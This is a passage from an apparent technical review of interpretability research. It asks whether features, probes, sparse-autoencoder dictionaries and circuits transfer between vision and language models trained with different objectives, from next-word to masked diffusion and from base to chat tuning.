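Consistency measures whether the pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. It doesn't measure how similar the models are. Suppose three models form three pairs, with CKA scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on flowers and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on satellite images. The consistency is 1, the maximum, although every score has changed. If the scores were instead 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on flowers and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 on satellite images, the models would be nearly the same on both datasets, but the consistency would be −1.

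Models trained on images with captions were the most alike, but self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities. Consistency was lowest between caption-trained and label-trained models. The objective made more difference than architecture or size. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so those features generalise poorly to images outside them.

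The group's consistency may also have a statistical explanation. Correlations tend to be higher when a group's scores are widely spread, as the second example suggests, because small changes then matter less. The 20 self-supervised models were very varied, including DINO, three MAEs and older networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotations. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this variety may contribute to the group's consistency. Because the group combines MAEs with joint-embedding models, the result also doesn't distinguish the effect of masking from that of contrast.

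In the sample, a model's objective is closely tied to its training data. The seven models trained on the largest datasets, with billions of images, all learned from captions. The nine trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, all learned from labels, and no caption-trained model used either version. Ciernik and colleagues also compared each of six reference models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each type of objective, with the wider groups. The pattern held, so architecture and size are unlikely explanations, but the six still differed in their training data. In a separate test on four convolutional networks, training on photographs of places instead of ImageNet noticeably changed the consistency.

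The study also found that models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, but many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues suggest the difference arises because varied photographs with rich backgrounds offer several ways to identify an object. These are raw scores, so the calibration dispute applies to them, but they give some reason not to infer shared features from shared accuracy.

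### Features in a shared dictionary

Similarity scores can't show which features two models share. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for individual neurons that respond to the same parts of the same images in different models, including label-trained networks, DINO, an MAE, CLIP and several image generators. It found matching neurons for object contours, object parts and colours. The matches show that some features recur across very different objectives, but not what share of a model's features do.

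Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to measuring that share by training one sparse autoencoder on three models at once. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with captions) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own set of directions $D^{(i)}$, but all three use the same list of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, a randomly chosen model's activations $A^{(i)}$ go through its encoder, and the resulting code has to reconstruct the activations of all three models:

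$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F .$$

A concept that is active for DINOv2 therefore also has to help predict what SigLIP and the label-trained model do with the same image.

To measure how widely a concept is shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it was active in each model. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of the total, the score is the normalised entropy

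$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i ,$$

which is 1 for a concept that is equally active in all three models and 0 for one that is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts, or about one in six, were at the maximum. A second group clustered around 0.6. A concept that is equally active in two models and absent from the third would score $\log 2/\log 3\approx 0.63$, so these concepts mostly belong to two of the three models. Few scored below 0.2.

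A concept can be active equally often in two models but on different images, so the table's first column gives a stricter measure. It shows how often a concept that is active in one model is active in all three at the same place in the same image. The second column gives the share of the shared concepts that also appear in a dictionary trained separately on one model, counting a match when the cosine similarity is above 0.5.

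| Model | Active in all three models at once | Also in the model's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 27% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 34% | 23% |
| Label-trained transformer | 33% | 38% |

By the stricter measure, most of the activity isn't common to all three models. The overlap was greater among the concepts that contribute most to reconstruction. Roughly the top hundred were active in all three models at once 50 to 80% of the time. Thasarathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between a concept's importance and the number of times it was active in all three models, and conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation comes from how they measure importance. The measure uses a concept's average activation, so concepts that are active more often tend to score higher on both importance and the number of joint activations.

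The training method also favours shared concepts, because a concept that only one model uses doesn't help reconstruct the other two. The small number of model-specific concepts may reflect the method as much as the models. The second column may instead understate how much the models share, because it lacks a same-model control like the one for Pythia and Mamba.

Concepts specific to one model are informative about its training objective. SigLIP had concepts that responded both to a thing and to its written name, which fits its training on captions. Concepts active only in DINOv2 included lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, slopes in the background and the corners of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these come from DINOv2's training, which matches different crops of an image and also predicts the features of masked patches. Because this training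 combines joint embedding with masking, DINOv2's differences from the other models can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Shared neurons in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger vision models share a greater proportion of their individual neurons, as might be expected if capable models converge. The researchers studied models of about 80 million to 5 billion parameters from OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio (a family of masked autoencoders), and paired each with image generators of similar size. They ran 50,000 generated images through both models in a pair and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, patch by patch. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart.

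For all three training objectives, the number of matches grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Larger models therefore share more neurons but a smaller fraction of them. With an exponent of 0.6, a 15-fold increase from 40,000 neurons to 600,000 gives about 5 times as many matches, so the matched fraction falls to about a third. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the generator's neurons that matched neurons in two other models, such as OpenCLIP and Pixio. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

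Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for space. Suppose that a network with $N$ neurons has more features than neurons, and that the feature of rank $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$. Let $s_r$ be how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network maximises $\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$ with a total budget for $\sum_r s_r$ that is proportional to $N$. Setting the marginal benefits equal gives

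$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,$$

and zero for all less important features. When these values are added up, the total is roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Only features with a neuron largely to themselves are easy to match between models, and their number grows more slowly than the network.

The explanation assumes that features have the same order of importance in both matched networks. A feature's importance is how much it helps to reduce the loss, so the order could well differ between networks trained with different losses. The similar exponents suggest that any such differences don't disrupt the trend, but they don't show that CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder share the same neurons.

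Two models can share features even when few of their neurons match, because a model can represent a feature as a direction spread over many neurons. A low match rate may also occur without any difference in objective. In language models that differed only in random seed, Dravid and colleagues matched about 12% of the neurons at 70 million parameters and 5% at 410 million. Vision models that differ only in seed need to be compared in the same way before anyone can attribute unmatched neurons to the objective.

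### A feature that is weak in a masked autoencoder

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, took one feature and looked for it in models with different objectives. The feature is whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. For patches with activations $x$ and $y$, their main probe computes

$$\sigma\big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\big),$$

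where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability and $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the activations onto a small number of dimensions.

A linear probe is badly suited to detecting whether two patches belong to the same object, because it can only add up a separate score for each patch. Suppose a model marks patches of one car with +1 and patches of another with −1. The sum of two marks is 2 or −2 for the same car and 0 for different cars, so no single threshold on it separates the cases. A quadratic probe can use the product, which is 1 for the same car and −1 for different cars. In DINOv2, the quadratic probe was clearly more accurate than the linear one, but *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) describes the relation as linearly decodable. An auditor who took that literally and used only linear probes could miss much of the signal.

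Because most pairs of patches belong to different objects, always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table shows the best accuracy at any layer for large vision transformers and how much of the gap between 72.6% and 100% each probe closed.

| Model | Best accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Depth of the best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Label-trained | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
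| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

A researcher who found this feature in DINOv2 could expect to find it in the label-trained model and CLIP, at a different depth, but would find little of it in the MAE. In this case, the objective seems to affect whether a feature recurs at all, as well as which direction encodes it. Li and colleagues argue that matching different crops of a scene rewards a model for keeping track of objects, and that labels and captions do so less directly. A model trained on reconstruction might have less use for this information if nearby colours and textures are usually enough to fill in a missing patch.

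The models also differ in their training data. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and the standard MAEs on ImageNet alone. The comparison between the MAE and the ImageNet-supervised model is therefore fairer, and it shows a smaller gap. The MAE may also encode the information in a form that these probes can't extract.

### The missing causal comparison

None of these studies traces a circuit in one vision model and then looks for the same circuit in a model with a different objective. Some do intervene on features. Li and colleagues removed the same-object signal from a model's activations, which made its performance on later tasks worse and worked against its training loss. Dravid and colleagues report that disabling the matched neurons sharply reduces a model's performance. These results are evidence that the features matter to the models that have them, but they don't establish whether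 models with different objectives compute and use a feature in the same way.

The effects of an intervention aren't comparable across these models because their outputs differ. A label-trained model produces category scores, DINO produces a vector, and an MAE produces pixels. Researchers could make the effects comparable by freezing every model and training the same kind of small readout on each, for example to judge whether two marked patches belong to the same object.

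Researchers would first train vision transformers of one size on the same images, altered in the same ways. The training objectives would be label prediction, joint embedding with masking, joint embedding without masking, and pixel reconstruction, each run with several random seeds. Researchers could then use activation patching on pairs of images in which two marked patches belong either to one long car (the clean image) or to two cars parked end to end (the corrupted image). Patching attention heads in both directions would show which heads are sufficient for the answer "same object" and which are necessary.

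Researchers should compare the heads' roles, such as whether they attend to other patches of the same object, and the sizes of their effects, rather than their positions. If roles and effect sizes differed no more between objectives than between seeds, the mechanism would recur despite the change of loss. Researchers could also fit a map from the DINO-style model to the others, use it to carry over the few dimensions that encode the same-object signal, and remove those dimensions. If the label-trained model then lost the ability but the MAE did not, that would suggest that the MAE, if its readout works at all, relies on something else.

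## Language models that predict the next word and models that fill in masks

Unlike the vision studies, research on text includes a causal comparison. Researchers have traced circuits in models that predict the next word, looked for those circuits in models that fill in masked words, and intervened on both kinds of model.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), an early study, compared objectives without tracing circuits. It used six-layer transformers trained on the same sentences to translate them, predict the next word or fill in masked words. For translation, it analysed only the part of the model that reads the source sentence. Its similarity measure gives two layers a full score whenever a linear map converts one into the other. By this measure, models with different objectives differed much more than models with different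 random seeds, even though the models with different objectives started from the same weights. A linear map fitted between two models should therefore lose more information when their objectives differ than when only their seeds do.

The training objective also affected what information each layer contained. In the next-word model, information about the current word declined from layer to layer as a prediction of the next word formed. In the masked model, it declined and then returned in the top two layers, because the last layer is used to predict the word at its own position. A probe for the current word should therefore work at the top of the masked model but less well at the top of the next-word model.

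The masked and translation models resembled each other more than either resembled the next-word model. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons: both models see the whole sentence, and both deal with the word at the current position instead of the next one. The first reason concerns the attention pattern, not the loss, so either could explain the resemblance. Most later comparisons have the same ambiguity.

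### Circuits before and after conversion

Training a masked diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers often take a next-word predictor and continue its training with masks. Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B in this way, and DiffuLLaMA-7B from LLaMA-2-7B. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits within each pair on four tasks:

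- Indirect object identification: complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- Greater-than: give a year later than the one in the prompt.
- Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24.
- Semantic infilling: supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

They classed the first two as prefix tasks, because the text to the left largely determines the answer, and the other two as global tasks. They tested whether a diffusion model predicted a word with more confidence when it was also given the text to the right.

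For each pair and task, they chose 500 examples that both models got right. Only about 20% of the Countdown problems qualified. They then scored every connection between components, such as the one from an attention head to a later layer. The score uses gradients to estimate how much the answer depends on what the connection carries, which avoids a separate patching run for each connection. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model.

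Edge overlap is the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in either set. With 1,000 connections per model, an overlap of $J$ means that the models share $2000J/(1+J)$ of them. The depth centre of gravity is the average layer, weighted by attribution:

$$\mathrm{CoG}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total attribution of the components in layer $l$. A circuit split equally between layers 4 and 20 has its centre at 12, so the centre doesn't show how widely a circuit is spread.

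| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Shared connections, approx. | Centre before conversion | Centre after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5/Dream | 0.193 | 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
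| Countdown | Qwen2.5/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5/Dream | 0.225 | 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the inherited pathways on prefix tasks, but reorganises the computation on global tasks and moves it to earlier layers. Interventions give this some support. Disabling the connections that both models used to identify indirect objects reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, disabling the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of a converted model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%.

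### Were the pathways preserved?

"Preserved" overstates these overlaps. About two thirds of Dream's strongest connections for indirect objects were not among Qwen's, and for DiffuLLaMA the figure is about five sixths. The overlap is still far above chance, since models of this size have roughly a million such connections, and two random sets of 1,000 would share about one. But an auditor with only Qwen's list wouldn't know which third of it applied to Dream.

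Overlap doesn't separate the two kinds of task either. In Qwen and Dream, it was higher for infilling, a global task, than for indirect objects. In the LLaMA pair, the overlap for greater-than was closer to the overlap for Countdown than to that for indirect objects.

The depth shifts fit the proposed division better, but the infilling shift depends on how many steps Dream takes to fill in its answer. The table's figure comes from a run with three steps. With two or four, Kong and colleagues found Dream's centre at about layer 10.6, only three layers earlier than Qwen's. That shift is smaller than the one for greater-than, a prefix task. Countdown is therefore the only task with strong evidence of a large move towards the early layers.

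Which connections are found also depends on the corrupted prompts that define the circuit. With a harder corruption of the indirect-object prompts, the overlap between Qwen and Dream doubled to 0.390. The published results for LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA are also inconsistent. The two models' lists of the 30 strongest connections for this task have 20 in common, which implies an overlap of at least 0.25 among the top 50, but the reported overlap is at most 0.123 for every set size from 50 to 1,000.

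The interventions have gaps too. The control matched only the number of connections, so the shared connections may simply have had higher scores than the unshared ones. For Countdown, Kong and colleagues don't report the same ablation in Qwen or LLaMA-2, so early layers might matter just as much in those models.

Even a well-supported difference within a pair wouldn't show that the objective caused it, because conversion also changed the attention pattern, the training data and the way the model produces its answer. Kong and colleagues decline to attribute differences to any one of these changes. The missing control is a copy of Qwen trained further on the same amount of Dream's data, but still to predict the next word.

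In Qwen, a few components strongly favoured particular names or digits, while in Dream this effect was spread more thinly over many components. Searching for one decisive head would therefore be less informative in Dream, even on a task where the two models' connections overlap.

### Induction with context on both sides

Induction heads allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers know in detail how these heads work in next-word predictors. If a text contains the tokens W X A Y R and later repeats W X, the induction circuit predicts A.

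The later of the circuit's two heads finds A by matching a query vector at the second X against a key vector at each earlier position. The query comes directly from the visible token X. Only the key depends on the early head, which marks A's position as following an X.

A masked model can't form the query in this way. If the later passage is W X ? Y R, where the question mark stands for a mask, the model has to predict the token at the mask itself. Every mask has the same embedding, so the model has no information at that position about what to search for until another head brings some in from the neighbouring tokens.

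Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small transformers of both kinds with the same architecture, data and settings. The models were attention-only, with one to three layers and three seeds for each depth. The test sequences were random tokens followed by an exact repetition, so knowledge of language couldn't help. The induction score is the gain in the correct token's log probability over a sequence without the repetition. A score of 3.46, for example, means the repetition makes the correct token about 32 times as likely.

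One-layer models of both kinds scored close to zero. In deeper models, induction appeared abruptly after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps. Two-layer masked models scored 4.13 when the original passage came before the mask and 4.07 when it came after, where a next-word predictor can't use it.

In the masked models, one head in the first layer copies information from the token to the left of the mask, and another from the token to the right. About four heads in the second layer then attend to a position with a matching neighbour and copy its token. The neighbour information supplies both the query and the key, which is the main difference from the next-word circuit.

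Catruna and Radoi tested this account by replacing the output of one head at a time with that head's average output on sequences without repetition. In two-layer models with scores of about 3.5 to 3.9, replacing the left-neighbour head's output lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5, and replacing the right-neighbour head's output lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. Replacing the output of any other first-layer head had a much smaller effect.

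They also tested prompts in which the two pathways supported different answers. One earlier passage matched only the token to the left of the mask and supported answer A, while another matched only the token to the right and supported B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the left-neighbour head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the right-neighbour head shifted it towards A, so either pathway can steer the answer on its own.

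The masked models' advantage came from having more context, since they were no better at predicting the next word. With only the nearby tokens on the left visible, the two-layer masked models scored 2.23, against 3.46 for the next-word models. With both sides visible, they scored 4.39, close to the sum of their two one-sided scores.

Induction therefore appears again, as it did in Mamba, but through a different circuit. An auditor who knew only the next-word circuit would have a good description of the algorithm but no reason to look for a right-neighbour head. They would also need to test the model on masked text, because the induction heads copy at the mask. The positions of the heads don't transfer even between masked models that differ only in seed.

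The masked models also represented the fraction of the text that is masked, a feature that would not help a next-word predictor and so would be missing from a catalogue of such a model's features. After the first layer, a linear probe could read this fraction at a single position with an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models never received it as an input. Increasing the represented fraction along the corresponding direction made predictions less certain, recovering about 40% of the effect of actually masking more text. An equal change in a random direction had little effect.

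These models are tiny, and some of the analysis used versions with their normalisation steps removed. The two kinds differ in attention pattern as well as loss, so much of the new circuitry may come from attending to text on both sides of a mask.

### Dictionaries for diffusion models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) make a stronger claim that the training objective matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion language models Dream, LLaDA, MDLM and SEDD. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture, size (124 million parameters) and training data, but different losses. MDLM learns to predict masked tokens, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts.

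The features of MDLM and SEDD had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. MDLM's features were closer to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which are over 50 times larger but were also trained to predict masked tokens. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective is the main influence on the geometry of features.

A low cosine is weak evidence for this, because even the nine Pythia models differed in orientation despite sharing an objective. Attributing the 0.08 to the loss would require the score for two MDLM models that differ only in seed. The higher scores for Dream and LLaDA are more interesting, but these models have much longer activation vectors than MDLM, so the scores also depend on how the comparison maps the features into a common space.

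Another of their measurements doesn't depend on orientation. For each feature, Zhou and colleagues computed an effect size $d$, the difference in its average activation between, say, positive and negative film reviews, in units of its standard deviation. The quantity

$$\frac{\left(\sum d\right)^2}{\sum d^2}$$

then estimates how many features carry the distinction. It equals 10 for ten equally strong features and is close to 1 if a single feature dominates. By this measure, SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many features as MDLM, and formality over 2.2 times as many. This is better evidence that the loss affects how a model divides up a concept, though it comes from one pair of models.

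Features in diffusion models also develop at particular stages of generation. In MDLM, which generates text over many steps, half of the growth in topic features occurred within the first 2% of steps, and half of the growth in sentiment features within the first 23%. In Dream, all the growth occurred in the last quarter of the steps, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's origin as a next-word predictor. A steering vector with the right direction can therefore still be inefficient if it is applied at the wrong steps. In their tests, steering mainly at the steps where a property was forming damaged the text less than steering equally at every step.

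Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained dictionaries with matching settings on two next-word predictors, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3, and two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA. They found interpretable features in the diffusion models and could steer with them, so the method carries over. But replacing Dream's activations in early layers with a sparse reconstruction sometimes reduced its prediction loss, an effect that was weak or absent in Qwen. An auditor who treats a small rise in loss as the normal sign of a good dictionary would have to adjust that standard for Dream.

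They tested dictionaries from Dream's base version on its instruction-tuned version, where they worked almost as well as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested. They didn't try Qwen's dictionaries on Dream, although the two models share an ancestor and have activation vectors of the same length.

### What Dream inherits from Qwen

Other evidence suggests that a Qwen dictionary might work in Dream. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer changes the activations. In LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, the first 13 or so layers changed the activations' direction very little. Dream's early layers did not show this pattern, and its changes across layers closely matched Qwen's.

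They checked this by skipping layers. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school maths problems with six layers skipped, while Qwen kept only 42% with four skipped. Dream was in between. This suggests that ancestry matters more than training objective, but the measure of layer similarity is coarse. It compares each layer with the next one in the same model, so two models could have identical profiles and no features in common. LLaDA also differs from the other two in its data and design.

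A more direct test is to move weights between the models. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of its instruction-tuned version and added a scaled copy of the difference to Dream's base weights. Without further training, Dream's score on a set of competition maths problems rose by 19.4 percentage points.

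A change to a weight matrix reads from some directions in activation space and writes to others. If conversion had rotated Dream's activations, Qwen's update would have used the wrong directions and acted mostly as noise. The update still worked in Dream, which suggests that Dream kept much of Qwen's coordinate system despite the change of objective and attention pattern. This is the best evidence so far for direct transfer across the two objectives, though Qin and colleagues transferred an ability, not a probe or a labelled feature.

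Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen and Dream on the same 100,000 maths examples, each with its own objective. The two weight updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.009. But when they applied each update to Dream, its activations changed in far more similar ways than they did under randomised updates. Two models can therefore learn similar things even when their weight changes look unrelated, so comparing weights alone can mislead.

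These results are compatible with the circuit comparison, because Dream could keep Qwen's directions while using different connections to solve Countdown. If it does, a probe would be more likely to transfer than a circuit, as the comparison of label-trained and contrastive vision networks also suggested.

### Embedding models

Developers can also use contrastive training to convert a next-word predictor into an embedding model, which search engines use to find relevant documents. They remove the output layer, combine the final activations into one vector per text, and train the model to give related texts similar vectors.

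In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same contrastive training to turn pairs of related language models into embedding models. In one pair, a model and a version of it given extra reinforcement learning had a neighbour overlap of 0.484 before conversion and 0.474 afterwards. A linear probe for news topics worked well when moved directly from one embedding model to the other.

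The second pair consisted of a maths model and a version fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. Converting both with identical contrastive training left the overlap between their neighbourhoods unchanged at 0.068. For this pair, earlier training mattered more than the final objective, though the contrastive training lasted only 781 steps.

Chan and colleagues compared embedding models with each other, so their work doesn't show whether a probe trained on a language model still works after that model is converted into an embedding model. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on an embedding model, E5. Matching the features in such a dictionary with those in one trained on the language model before conversion would show which features contrastive training keeps.

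### Separating the loss from the attention pattern

Matched pre-training is feasible at small scale. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained both kinds of model on the same data with the same compute. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the order in which models predict tokens. But the loss and the attention pattern normally still change together in such pairs.

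Researchers could separate the effects of the attention pattern and the loss by training a third model to fill in masks while attending only to the left. The reverse combination isn't possible, because a next-word predictor that could attend to the right would copy the answer. If the left-only masked model developed the ordinary next-word circuits, the attention pattern would explain most of the differences described above, and if it developed something else, the loss would be responsible. Induction is a good first case, because a left-only masked model still has to build its query from a neighbour, but the right-neighbour head should disappear.

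Such an experiment would need more than one way of corrupting the prompts, because the overlap between Qwen and Dream changed so much with the corruption used. It would also have to specify which positions to compare. A next-word model predicts a token from the position before it, while a masked model predicts it at the mask, so activations at the same position don't serve the same function.

Researchers could test direct transfer without any new training. They could run Qwen's dictionaries and probes on Dream's activations, at both masked and visible positions, and compare the results with those from Dream's own dictionaries and probes. They could also disable Qwen's strongest connections for indirect objects in Dream, without first checking which ones Dream shares, and compare the damage with the damage from disabling Dream's own strongest connections.

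## Features before and after chat tuning

Chat tuning turns a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and, usually, by preference training. Like the conversion of Qwen into Dream, it changes the objective, but it doesn't change the attention pattern or the way the model generates text, so it is a simpler test of how a new objective affects a model's features. The model may acquire new features, which would be missing from a dictionary made for the base model. It may instead use old features in new situations. The dictionary would then have every entry, but an auditor could no longer rely on its descriptions of when each feature is active.

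### Dictionaries moved between base and chat models

The most direct check is to train an SAE on one of the two models and apply it unchanged to the other. In 2024, researchers did this at a middle layer of Mistral-7B, using pre-training text. The loss column shows how much the model's next-word loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations.

| Dictionary from | Applied to | Variance explained | Rise in loss | Active features per token |
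|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 68.1% | 0.12 | 95 |
| Base | Chat | 60.9% | 0.10 | 126 |
| Chat | Chat | 69.2% | 0.08 | 101 |
| Chat | Base | 52.6% | 0.28 | 72 |

The base model's dictionary explained about 8 percentage points less of the chat model's variance than the chat model's own dictionary did. Dictionaries moved between separately trained Pythia models had negative scores in the later layers, so the chat model must have kept most of the base model's directions.

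The chat dictionary did worse on the base model than the base dictionary did on the chat model. If chat tuning only added features, the opposite should happen, because a chat dictionary would contain the old features as well as the new ones. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since the base dictionary used 126 features per token on the chat model and the chat dictionary used only 72 on the base model. The asymmetry was also reversed in Qwen1.5-0.5B, where the base dictionary explained 59.2% of the variance in the chat model (against 76.1% for the chat dictionary), while the chat dictionary explained 69.9% in the base model (against 74.4% for the base dictionary).

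On about 50 instructions, the base dictionary explained 52.3% of the variance on the user's prompt tokens, compared with 62.6% for the chat dictionary. On the chat model's responses, the figures were 49.7% and 54.4%. Both dictionaries were trained on pre-training text, which is unlikely to activate many chat-specific features, so a dictionary trained on conversations might have shown a larger gap.

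All these figures exclude a small number of activations with unusually large norms. In Mistral's chat model, these come from about 0.2% of tokens, nearly all of them line breaks or the marker that opens a text. With these tokens included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model, while the chat dictionary explained 69.4%. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens raised its score to 65.4%, compared with the 800 million tokens needed to train the chat dictionary.

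Transfer failed much more severely on Gemma v1 2B. Even without the high-norm activations, the base dictionary's explained variance in the chat model was about −1,500%, and inserting its reconstruction raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. A dictionary trained on the chat model itself explained 79.1% of the variance, so SAEs can work on this model. Transfer probably failed because the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ much more than those of other such pairs. As with the early and late Pythia checkpoints, a dictionary may not transfer directly between models with a shared ancestor if the weights have changed enough.

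### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active on each token. Moving from pre-training text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2 to 3% added by moving from the base model to the chat model. Dictionaries trained on the base models were about 9% worse than those trained on the chat models. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

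One explanation for this good transfer, which Wang and colleagues also found in the diffusion model Dream (see above), is that the two models' activations are nearly the same, so anything that reconstructs one will reconstruct the other. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9. These were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each one they computed

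$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{IR}=\frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction and $F$ is the set of active features. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, that means the two shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

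Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that chat tuning changes when existing features are active and creates few or no new ones. The measurements fit that account but don't establish it. With an ER of 0.5, up to half of the squared change could be something the base dictionary can't express. Overlap also had to fall somewhat, because they selected tokens on which the activations differ, and a dictionary that reconstructs both accurately has to describe them differently. Because only the top 100 features count, even a small change can replace the weakest ones. A useful baseline would be the overlap after adding random noise of the same size as the change to the base activations.

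### A quarter of the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B as a specific case. They computed the chat model's refusal direction in the usual way. They chose the 64 base-dictionary features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions, and found the non-negative combination of these features that best matched the refusal direction.

The cosine similarity between the combination and the direction was 0.51, so the combination accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2\approx0.26$). This is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of about $\sqrt{64/2304}\approx0.17$, even with weights of either sign. Choosing the features by their activity in the base model instead gave a cosine of 0.34, and only 5 of the 64 features were the same.

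The captured quarter affects the chat model's behaviour. Adding the combination of features to the model's activations on harmless prompts made it refuse about half of them, while the combination chosen from the base model caused refusals less than 5% of the time. So the old dictionary contains features that contribute to refusal and respond to harmful instructions in the chat model.

The missing three quarters could have several explanations. The method selects features that become more active on harmful instructions and can't give any of them a negative weight, so it leaves out features that these instructions normally switch off. The dictionary may also lack an entry for something the base model represents, because harmful requests are rare in the text used to train it. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which base-model dictionaries trained on chat-focused data could approximate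 refusal directions, which favours this explanation. Or chat tuning may have created something new. Repeating the procedure with a dictionary trained on the chat model would help distinguish these explanations. If 64 of its features also reached only about 0.51, the limit would come from the method rather than from using features learned before chat tuning.

The small overlap of 5 features is also hard to interpret because part of the difference between the two sets may come from the prompt format. Galichin and colleagues measured the chat model at the last token of its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the base model at a line break after a plain instruction.

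### Crosscoders

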